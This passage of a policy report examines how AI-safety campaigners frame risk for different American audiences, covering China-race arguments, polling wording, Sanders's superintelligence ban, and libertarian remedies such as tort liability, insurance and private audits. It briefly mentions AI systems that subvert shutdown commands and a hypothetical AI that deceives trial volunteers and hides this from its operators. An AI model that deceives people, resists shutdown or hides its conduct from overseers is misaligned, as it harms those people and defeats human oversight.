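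The industry's political groups also use the argument. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future promised at its launch to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* relays a WIRED report that Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to a political fundraising group with tech industry backers, was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's progress.

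### Where the arguments part

The argument for speed assumes that the first country to build a powerful AI system will control it, while the argument for caution assumes that the country may fail to, in which case winning the race protects nobody. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice between these arguments depends on that assumption.

A planner who thinks AI is hard to control might estimate, for example, that a loss of control in either country would do 100 units of harm to the United States, and that a Chinese lead in AI would do 20.

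| | Chance of losing control | Chance that China leads | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 30% | 50% | 40 |
| Only the United States slows down | 25% | 100% | 45 |
| Both slow down | 10% | 50% | 20 |

Even this worried planner should not slow down alone, because her expected loss would be 45, compared with 40 for racing and 20 for slowing down together. If China has a probability p of keeping an agreement, the expected loss from signing one is 20p + 45(1 − p), which is lower than 40 whenever p is above 20%. A second planner thinks losing control is only a tenth as likely in every case. Her expected loss is 13 for racing, 22.5 for slowing down alone and 11 for slowing down together, so she should sign only if she is at least 83% sure that China will comply. The two planners can therefore disagree about a treaty even if they agree on how likely China is to comply.

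The estimate of p matters too, and talk of a race may lower it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to race once the idea of a race takes hold. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), drawing on 2018 work by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had already argued that a race makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely, whether the race is real or only a story.

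Some rules avoid this dilemma. A test that delays a release by two weeks gives China very little, so the argument for speed is much weaker against testing than against a pause.

### What people choose, and how the wording matters

In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether they preferred a careful approach to AI, to manage the risks, or rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. Men, Republicans, conservatives and voters aged 65 and over were more likely than others to choose speed, but a majority of each group preferred caution.

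Other pollsters have offered a similar choice in different words. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey done with the Special Competitive Studies Project. *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (America's New Majority Project, 2024) reports a May 2024 survey of 2,000 registered voters, run with Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich. The pollsters asked the same question twice and mentioned China in between.

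| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Caution (%) | Speed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80 | 9 |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage the risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 80 | 20 |
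| America's New Majority Project, before China came up | Put limits on development | Develop AI as quickly as possible | 66 | 19 |
| America's New Majority Project, after China came up | Put limits on development | Develop AI as quickly as possible | 50 | 33 |
| AI Policy Institute, in TIME | Use the American lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, with safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | 50 | 23 |

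Respondents favor caution every time, but by margins from 17 to 71 points, partly because the questions attach different drawbacks to each option. Fox News gave the careful approach a benefit and no drawback, and hardly anyone is against being careful. Gallup named a drawback, slower development, but did not say who would gain from the delay. Sponsors can also tilt the choice through their wording. In another question, the AI Policy Institute described caution as preventing the release of tools that "terrorists and foreign adversaries" could use, and 75% of both parties chose it. Because that option is a security message, the result can't show that voters put safety ahead of security.

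The fairest way to ask about AI regulation is to mention that it might cause the United States to fall behind China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that in April 2026 Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. A majority did, and more Republicans supported stricter rules than opposed them. But in March 2025, when the firm asked only about the lead, a majority also wanted to keep it and to slow China's progress.

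Support for competing is strongest when poll questions don't ask respondents to choose between it and something else. In spring 2025, 72% of Americans rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) treats this as "a resounding yes" to whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win. In June 2026, Pew found that 43% called leadership extremely or very important. The gap is largely due to the different scales, because another 34% told Pew that leadership was "somewhat" important, and many of them would probably have given RAND a 6 or a 7. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, slightly under half called competing with China extremely or very important, while eight in ten said the same of human control.

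Polls can also omit the China argument. In August 2025 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults five arguments for testing AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan, and five against. Between 59% and 69% found each argument against testing convincing, but 79% overall and 84% of Republicans ended up in favor of testing. None of the arguments against testing mentioned China, although that is the objection senators raise most readily.

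### Agreements with other countries

Americans are much more divided over working with other governments than over pace. Fox News found in May 2026 that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Democrats leaned toward coordination and Republicans toward acting alone, while independents split evenly. Voters over 65 favored coordination more than those under 30 did.

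Distrust of China is one likely reason. In the May 2024 survey, 74% of voters had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement to limit AI. The share was 82% among Republicans and 66% among Democrats.

Distrust of China can also lead people toward a treaty. In Engagious's dial tests, some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, evidently taking "binding" to mean that China could not ignore it. They had just heard a script about how dangerous AI could become, whereas Fox News polled voters without any such preparation, and its phrase "act independently" could appeal to anyone who dislikes foreign bodies telling Americans what to do. Engagious doesn't say how many men raised the worry about China, and it may have been a handful. Still, the result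 suggests that a campaigner who wants a treaty should explain to conservatives how inspectors would catch cheating before praising cooperation.

People in other countries may be easier to persuade. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in China, India, Brazil, South Africa, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which respondents judged proposed rules whose features varied at random. On average, they preferred international to national regulation and safety to innovation. This average covers all seven countries, so it doesn't contradict the American split. General support for regulating AI was among the highest in China, which is some evidence that the Chinese public is not demanding a race, though public opinion constrains the government less there than it would in a democracy.

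### Experiments with a China frame

Very few experiments have randomly varied what people read about China and AI. The most direct is reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from GovAI, a research group then based at Oxford. All participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning, and some also read a short news article. One version said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead and quoted a national security official. Another said that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

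Participants then said whether the country should invest more in military AI, even if that worsened the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The article in favor of investment did not measurably change either answer. The article that quoted Musk lowered agreement with military investment by 27% and made people more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. Most people had not seen them that way, as the correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military AI.

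The finding is useful but tentative, because the drop in support for military investment was the only clear effect among six comparisons and could be due to chance. The Hawking article made almost the same point and had no detectable effect. Even the control group read about an arms race, so the experiment can't show what happens when a campaign brings up China with people who weren't thinking about it. GovAI (2019) calls its results "more suggestive than conclusive," and it collected them years before ChatGPT was released.

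The 2024 survey covers that gap, though less rigorously. Between the two identical questions, its pollsters told everyone that slowing AI in the United States could make China the world leader and asked which was the greater risk. Some 43% chose China's lead, and 36% chose rapid American development. The share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible then rose by 14 points overall, with increases of 16 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. However, the survey had no control group, and the repeated question began with "Now," which invites people to reconsider. The sponsor still advises readers that the threat from China "can soften support for restrictions."

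Stone's British experiment gives some support to that reading, since adding "before China does" made one segment keener on building AI at home.

### Winning a hearing for the wrong conclusion

Opening with national security will probably get the attention of people who ignore other warnings about AI. But the groups that rated Seismic's weapons messages highest, Trump voters and the oldest respondents, also care most about the United States leading in AI. Pew found that 54% of Republicans call American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats, and that 56% of people over 65 do, compared with 26% of those under 30. Many of them may also think the United States is behind. Among all adults, 36% believe China is more advanced in AI and 12% believe the United States is.

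The risk that a security message will strengthen the case for faster AI development seems to depend on which threat it names. Terrorists are not competing to build the most powerful model, so a warning about them gives no reason to hurry. A warning about theft supports putting security before speed, because if China can steal American models, every advance by a careless American company is also a Chinese advance. A warning that China is catching up does the most to help those who favor speed, because the obvious response is to develop AI faster. No experiment has compared the three, so this ranking rests on the logic of the arguments and on one uncontrolled survey.

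A campaign could cheaply test whether a message about China also increases support for racing by asking about both racing and its own policy. Suppose 2,000 people read a letter about China and 2,000 read nothing. Support for testing AI systems is 74% among the readers and 70% among the others, while support for building AI as fast as possible is 28% among the readers and 20% among the others. The margin of error on each difference is about 3 points, so both are probably real, and the letter has raised support for racing by twice as much as support for testing. If a letter about terrorists or theft raised support for testing by the same 4 points without raising support for racing, the campaign should send that one and save its reply about China for audiences who bring up China themselves.

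## Progressive and anti-corporate arguments about AI danger

Arguments about China concern which country should control powerful AI, while progressives who warn about AI are more interested in who controls it inside a country and who bears the consequences when it goes wrong. The best known of these progressives is Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2016 and 2020. In September 2026 he announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

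### The argument step by step

The anti-corporate case runs as follows:

1. A few companies profit from a technology that their own leaders call dangerous.
2. If the technology causes harm, most of the cost falls on the public.
3. The companies use their wealth to weaken the rules that should restrain them.
4. Voters should therefore decide, through their governments, what the companies may build.

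The claim about a few companies rests on the cost of building AI. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report from the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the industry's current course, says that around 2012 researchers learned they could greatly improve AI by giving existing methods more data and computing power. The largest technology companies had the most of both, and they quickly hired the people who could use them. By 2025 the institute counted six main companies: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. It doubts that the newer ones are real challengers, since Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic.

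The AI Now Institute argues that companies keep the gains from AI while workers get less secure jobs and taxpayers support the industry through subsidies and contracts. Its co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that the industry poses risks to the economy whether or not AI is a financial bubble (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

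The same reasoning applies to a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $50 billion by releasing a system early, with a 1% chance of a disaster that does $20 trillion of damage. The company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, and an early release looks profitable. The expected damage to society is 1% of $20 trillion, or $200 billion. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a company could take the risk without malice.

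Most of the evidence of political influence concerns money. In a Senate speech on December 2, 2026, Sanders urged Congress to stand up to the "hundreds of millions of dollars" that "Big Tech oligarchs" spend on campaigns and lobbying (Yeni Şafak, *Sanders calls artificial intelligence 'a national emergency' in Senate speech*). His adviser Faiz Shakir says many Democrats are silent because the industry has let politicians know that "they're coming after you" (The New Republic, *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act*). Companies also gain influence when officials rely on them to report the risks of their own products, which Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls a conflict of interest.

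Sanders therefore argues for democratic control. When he announced the proposed ban, he said, "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

But if companies can buy influence over the rules, they can probably buy influence over a new regulator too. One Californian told a focus group run for TechEquity that corporate lobbyists "will control whatever commission we set up." In the project's survey, only 35% of Californians trusted their state government to control AI, and 32% trusted the federal government. Sanders's bill would create a cabinet department whose head the president would choose. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only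 encourage superintelligence." A ban is less vulnerable to this problem than a licensing system because officials have less to decide, though someone still has to judge which systems it covers.

### From data centers to loss of control

Sanders came to AI through his campaign against billionaires. In 2025 he toured the country attacking "oligarchy," and he now names the same billionaires, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, in his speeches on AI.

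The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders drafted in March, shows how he combines warnings about present harm and catastrophe. Its opening findings quote business leaders at length, including Dario Amodei, who predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and the software billionaire Larry Ellison, who expects constant recording to keep citizens "on their best behavior." The findings also include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out."

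The act would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws requiring the government to approve AI products before release and workers to share in the gains. The laws would also have to prevent new data centers from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or receiving subsidies, require them to create union jobs, and let local communities reject them.

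Only the approval of products bears directly on catastrophic risk. A moratorium would slow the growth of computing power for training AI, but a company could still train a dangerous system in an existing data center. People who work in AI also complain that moratoria push construction abroad, according to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026). The act is meant to limit that by banning exports of American computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws.

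The September bill addresses loss of control itself. Sanders wrote it with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. It would permanently ban superintelligence and systems that can subvert shutdown commands, and pause other advanced AI until a new department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Casar said the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more advanced AI without human input.

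In his December speech, Sanders listed threats to jobs, privacy, children and democracy, then said his greatest concern was the future of the human race. He compared AI to a toy that injures children or a restaurant that makes its customers sick, either of which officials would quickly stop. He said critics who call him an alarmist are asking the public to trust the decency of the billionaires who own AI companies (Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026)).

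The point about billionaires gives people a reason to doubt the companies' assurances, but it doesn't show that an AI system would escape control, so Sanders relies on Hinton and other scientists for that claim. Ownership matters less to this risk than to jobs or surveillance, because a system built by a government or a cooperative could also escape. Sanders's bill accounts for this by banning superintelligence for everyone and seeking international agreements. But a voter who has absorbed only the message about oligarchs might be satisfied with a wealth tax or a publicly owned AI company.

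The AI Now Institute's case also partly conflicts with warnings about loss of control. The institute argues that AI often fails at basic tasks and that its value is inflated, but an AI system would have to be extremely capable to overpower people. Someone convinced that AI is mostly hype has good reason to dismiss that danger. Khlaaf describes a catastrophic risk that fits the institute's view. She warns that using an unreliable model to operate nuclear facilities could cause catastrophic failures, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article.

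Another difficulty is that progressives already wanted many of the remedies. According to the jasmi.news essay, AI has become a new justification for old policies, such as single-payer health care and a billionaire tax in Sanders's case. His followers may welcome the connection, but conservatives could take it as a sign that the danger is a pretext, a reaction consistent with solution aversion.

### The objection that extinction is a distraction

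Many on the left have long considered warnings of extinction harmful. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that forecasts become less certain the further ahead they look, so it is more useful to tackle harms that researchers have already documented, such as facial recognition that restricts people's freedom. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) calls the extinction thesis an ideological distraction from concentrated corporate power.

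In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the objection in detail. They take long-term risks seriously, but they reject the reasoning of longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. On that view, even a 1% chance of human extinction outweighs any present harm, including violations of people's rights, because the number of possible future people is almost unlimited. Loi and colleagues add that the 1% is only an opinion, since nobody can observe how often superintelligence destroys humanity.

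They also think extinction risk is a convenient subject for AI companies, which will keep profiting if AI stays under control and will have no profits to worry about if it kills everyone. Companies can therefore fund research on extinction and look responsible without changing how they do business now. They say funding also favors this research, and cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety.

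Others accuse AI companies of flattering themselves when they warn of catastrophe, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* made this case in October 2026. In it, the linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists too readily believe industry insiders who promise wonders or predict doom, and push critics aside.

### Replies to the objection

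Warnings now have drawbacks for the companies. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* notes that politicians have used them to call for pauses, while the companies need fast growth to justify their valuations. If the warnings are marketing, the article concludes, they are "a massive failure." By December, Amodei had announced that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models. Some AI company employees have also endorsed Sanders's bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Loi and colleagues wrote before these events, and their claim that the subject has no drawbacks for the companies now looks weaker.

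Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* holds that AI safety advocates can be sincere and still be mistaken. The essay treats AI mainly as an amplifier of existing dangers, such as pandemics and cyberattacks, and denies that warnings of extinction help with them. But it credits safety advocates with noticing how little governments spend on preventing disasters. A 2019 report from a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year, and governments have still provided only a fraction of the money.

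Concern about extinction doesn't require longtermism either. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of killing them all amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Loi and colleagues could fairly reply that the 1% is a guess, but that doesn't justify treating the chance as zero.

The Californian survey suggests that these warnings had not distracted the public from present harms by 2025, since people worried far more about deepfakes than about AI taking control of nuclear weapons. The objection that the warnings are a distraction is stronger for foundations and legislators, who have limited money and time. Sanders's data center bill covers both kinds of danger instead of choosing between them, though having so many conditions makes it harder to pass.

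### Who has moved since 2025

Sanders has moved the furthest. In February 2026 he spoke to the Senate about AI and robots transforming the world (Congressional Record, 2026). In April he hosted American and Chinese scientists for a public discussion of extinction, where he compared AI to "a runaway train with no brakes" (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, 2026). Five months later he proposed the ban, and he plans to reintroduce it in January. Casar, who chairs the Progressive Caucus, wants the bill to be a top priority for Democrats, but that doesn't mean the caucus's members support it.

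Some safety groups have moved toward the left's concerns. A jasmi.news essay recounts that when its writer raised AI's effects on workers in early 2025, people in the field told her they didn't worry much about short-term harms. By the spring of 2026, some of the same organizations were looking for unlikely allies to fight for a pause.

In November 2026 the AI Now Institute was still promoting Khlaaf's distinction between real safety concerns and "unsubstantiated extinction claims." But it agrees with safety campaigners about self-regulation, and one of its scientists said in September that letting the industry regulate itself would never be reliable enough.

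Unions have so far focused mainly on AI's present harms. The New York State Senate (2026) invited labor representatives to speak first at a January hearing on AI. The chair opened the hearing by describing a lawsuit over discrimination in AI résumé screening and reports of chatbots driving vulnerable users toward self-harm, neither of which involves a catastrophe. A union that wants limits on automated hiring could support independent testing of AI, but it has no obvious reason to prioritize superintelligence.

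### Public opinion on the companies and data centers

Many people in both parties believe that AI will enrich the few. TechEquity found that 59% of Californians were concerned that only the wealthiest households and corporations would benefit, and it reports that Democrats and Republicans shared this concern. Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026) reports that only 13% of voters in a national Morning Consult poll named families or workers as the beneficiaries of Trump's AI policies. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, took part in that poll.

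Democrats and Republicans agree most closely about technology companies' political influence. In a poll of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy (Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*). Only 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted the companies to give safety enough priority.

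The parties are further apart on data centers. In the August 2026 survey, they differed by 24 points in opposition to a local one, compared with 7 points on political influence. The polls differ in date and method, but they suggest that a campaigner who wants Republican support would do better to raise lobbying before data centers. Sanders cited 70% opposition nationally and victories in 46 of 47 communities, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Neither figure shows how many opponents blame billionaires, and in the August survey the most common reason for opposition was the environment.

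Anger at the industry can also become dangerous. In spring 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and someone fired 13 shots at the house of an Indiana councilman who had approved a data center and left a note opposing data centers. According to the jasmi.news essay, the first attacker had joined an online PauseAI group and written that AI executives were gambling with people's lives. Nobody has shown that campaign messages caused either attack, but speakers who cast people or companies as villains have a particular duty to reject violence.

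### The center-left objection

Some Democrats think attacking technology companies is a losing strategy. They argue that people who say they distrust "Big Tech" still like its products, care more about other issues, and turn against regulation once they learn what it would change. The main evidence comes from the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that describes itself as a center-left coalition for technology policy.

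Chamber of Progress' *Voters Support Tech Regulation But Rank It Low Priority* reports that 83% of voters valued Amazon's free shipping for Prime members and 82% valued Google Maps in search results. After hearing that a proposal would ban Amazon Basics products, 49% said they were more likely to oppose it. The group's *Voter sentiment on tech policy comes into focus*, based on a poll of 4,637 voters in eight battleground states before the 2024 election, concludes that they preferred creating technology jobs to a crackdown. The group's chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, blamed Democrats after their defeat that year for spending too much energy on "corporate bogeymen" (Chamber of Progress' *New Election Exit Polling*).

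*Proceed with Caution*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, finds a similar reluctance about government. Most voters (52%) thought parents should be mainly responsible for keeping children safe online, while 37% wanted the government to set basic standards. But 52% of Democrats wanted the government to set them.

The Chamber of Progress chose how to describe the bills to voters, and the bills' supporters would have described them differently. Its polls also tested rules for shopping and search, and a person can like free shipping and still not want Amazon to build a system that nobody can control. The midterms are further evidence against the objection, since Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won three governorships. But other issues may have decided those races, and AI ranks low among voters' priorities, which supports the claim that few people vote on it.

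The objection applies more to some of Sanders's proposals than to others. A ban on superintelligence takes away nothing that people use today, so opponents have no equivalent of Google Maps to defend. A halt to new data centers could make existing AI services slower or more expensive, and a pause on advanced AI would delay products that people may expect, including medical ones. Opponents will probably describe these drawbacks to voters, and none of the polls on AI's beneficiaries shows how much support would remain afterward.

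## Arguments for AI safety rules addressed to libertarians and free-market audiences

Libertarians think people should be free to live and trade as they like as long as they leave others the same freedom, and they distrust a government that does much more than protect that freedom. A cabinet department for AI is one of the least attractive remedies a campaigner could offer them. Campaigners who want their support start from consent, property and competition, and mostly end up proposing lawsuits, insurance and private inspection. If people doubt a danger because they dislike the proposed remedy, an effect called solution aversion, then a remedy they like may make the danger easier to believe.

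### What libertarians value

*Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) uses surveys that Americans filled in on YourMorals.org between 2007 and 2011. Of about 158,000 participants, 11,994 called themselves libertarians. The table shows average scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, for the moral foundations and two kinds of liberty.

| Concern | Libertarians | Liberals | Conservatives |
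|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 2.73 | 3.68 | 3.03 |
| Fairness | 3.09 | 3.76 | 3.02 |
| Loyalty | 2.25 | 2.14 | 3.12 |
| Authority | 2.16 | 2.12 | 3.32 |
| Purity | 1.35 | 1.37 | 3.00 |
| Freedom to live as one chooses | 4.47 | 3.89 | 3.51 |
| Freedom from economic interference | 4.27 | 2.32 | 3.88 |

A patriotic letter written for conservatives probably wouldn't persuade many libertarians, and a letter about care, the safest choice for the general public, might not either. Libertarians also scored lowest on sympathy for others and highest on reactance, the tendency to resist being told what to do. The study didn't test any messages, but campaigners might reasonably conclude from these scores that they should argue from liberty and avoid giving orders.

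The sample was also unusual, because participants chose to visit a website about morality and 80% of the libertarians were men. Iyer and colleagues wrote the liberty questions partly because libertarians had complained that the existing questionnaire left out their core value, so libertarians' high scores on those questions are unsurprising.

The Market Optimists in Diffusion's Californian survey are a related audience. They were the only segment to rate the industry's message, "Trust Innovators," above the other messages, but 48% of them preferred strong laws, while 37% preferred to trust companies. Diffusion sorted people by their views on AI and didn't ask whether they were libertarians, so the two groups aren't equivalent. Among Market Optimists, 59% had no college degree, whereas 79% of Iyer's libertarians were in college or had graduated.

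Market Optimists also responded less favorably when a question mentioned China. Diffusion asked how important it was for America to advance AI, and those who called it important outnumbered the rest by 77 percentage points. The margin fell to 44 points when the question added "before China does." If about 100 Market Optimists saw each version, the drop has a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so it is probably real. Diffusion thinks the added wording sounded to them like government overreach.

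Many people outside this audience want rules but doubt that officials can write them well. In an April 2023 Fox News poll, 71% of Republicans thought it important for the federal government to regulate AI, but only 31% had some confidence that it could do so properly.

### A risk of death without consent

Most libertarians accept that nobody may fire a gun at a stranger, even if the bullet misses. The rights argument extends this to AI. If a company builds a system that might kill people who never agreed to the risk, and the company could never pay for the damage, it is taking something that belongs to those people. *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "an indirect form of probabilistic theft." Nobody could collect compensation after an extinction, so the post argues that developers would have to pay everyone in advance.

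One commenter worked out a rough price for the risk of an AI apocalypse. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, put the chance of one before 2100 at 0.38%. If the world is worth 20 years of global output, or about $2,000 trillion, the expected loss is $7.6 trillion, or about $100 billion a year over 77 years. Under the same formula, anyone whose activities had a 1 in 25 million chance of ending the world would pay $1 million a year, which the commenter suspected was absurd.

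Other commenters thought the proposal wasn't libertarian at all. It would punish people for harm they had not caused, based on a probability chosen by an official, and officials could use the same power against almost any activity they disliked. Requiring consent is also a problem, because if every person may set a price for accepting the risk, one person who refuses any sum can stop the whole industry. And if a predicted harm is enough to justify a charge, a believer could demand payment for behavior he thinks will bring divine punishment on the city.

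One reply to the last objection is that courts can separate real harms from imaginary ones as long as people broadly agree about cause and effect. That works for lead dust and litter, but people don't yet agree about whether AI could cause extinction, so a court would face the same question that divides the public.

The rights argument also doesn't cover some catastrophes. A commenter pointed out that libertarian principles give little basis for objecting if AI systems gradually outcompete people for every job and buy up their property through voluntary sales, because nobody has used force or fraud. The argument therefore addresses the fear that AI will kill people better than the fear that it will leave them powerless.

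The post's author replied that he was making a point about principle and had no workable policy to offer. Campaigners can use the point to give libertarians a reason of their own to object to reckless AI development, but they would still need to offer a remedy.

### Making developers pay

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has the most developed remedy, which is to make AI developers liable for the harm they cause. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) shares the progressives' premise that developers take too many risks because other people bear most of the harm, and most free-market economists would accept that too. If developers had to pay for the harm, they could decide for themselves how to make their systems safer, without an official telling them how.

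Existing law falls short in two ways. First, a victim usually has to prove negligence by naming a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and courts don't count "not building the system" as one. Weil would apply strict liability instead, as Paul Ohm told senators at Hawley's hearing. Second, no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, a gap that also weakens Hawley's liability bill.

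Weil proposes making companies pay for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part and hides this from its operators. If 100 people each suffer $100,000 of harm, the total is $10 million. The jury also decides that releasing such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

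Courts would have to change their practice to allow this. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to approve punitive damages many times larger than the compensation. Here they would be 200 times larger. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the change. The award also depends heavily on the jury's guess at the chance of catastrophe. If the jury put it at 0.02%, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million, and no expert can reliably tell that probability from the higher estimate. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how a particular system failed.

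He concedes that the scheme works badly if a catastrophe is likely to come without smaller failures first. He also admits, in a discussion of his summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that companies might learn to prevent small failures without making a catastrophe much less likely, so he would base the damages on how closely the two are connected. Liability also doesn't cover races between companies. If one lab publishes a model and its rivals cut corners to keep up, no court would hold the first lab liable for what the rivals release.

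### Who would insure the companies

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance that increases with the dangerous abilities of their systems. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover a system, or raise enough money to cover the risk itself, could not release it. This would bring in a cautious decision-maker even if the company's leaders dismissed the danger. Weil calls the requirement a bit of a hybrid between liability and regulation, and a libertarian could fairly object that an insurer with a veto over new products is in effect a licensing office.

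Companies may not be able to buy enough insurance against AI losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but insurers are adding exclusions as losses mount. If insurers refused to cover catastrophes at all, a requirement to insure against them would effectively ban the activities it applied to.

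*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests two ways to fund insurance against AI disasters. Insurers could sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if a disaster happens. Buyers would struggle to price the bonds because they know much less about the systems than the AI companies do. Alternatively, the leading AI companies could form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its customers own, and cover one another. Members would understand the technology better than bond buyers, and each would have a reason to watch its careless rivals. But they could also use the mutual to set terms that a newcomer couldn't afford.

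The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear operators to buy insurance and capped their liability, leaving the public to bear any costs beyond the cap. Weil thinks copying the cap for AI makes no sense, because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe.

### Private auditors and California's SB 813

Another proposal leaves inspection to private firms, which would compete for business and might keep up with the technology better than a government agency. Governor Newsom signed a California version of this on September 9, 2026. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, as the bill's source. The last Senate vote was 37 to 0, and LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records 67 to 6 in the Assembly.

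Under the earlier drafts, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves, the state attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. That protection would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have weakened the lawsuits Weil relies on.

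Legislators dropped the bargain. The signed text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. No company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of that system to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An auditor may accept a normal fee from the company it examines, but the fee can't depend on the result.

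*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework." According to CIO Dive, Newsom also signed a companion bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors.

SB 813 may create a market for trustworthy audits, but it doesn't show that private auditors can replace a regulator, because a company that expects to fail an audit can choose not to order one. Even with the ban on payment by results, an auditor who gives bad news may lose next year's contract. Companies would have more reason to seek audits if insurers demanded them or juries punished companies that skipped them, so the auditing proposal probably needs Weil's liability rules to work.

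### AI in the hands of the state

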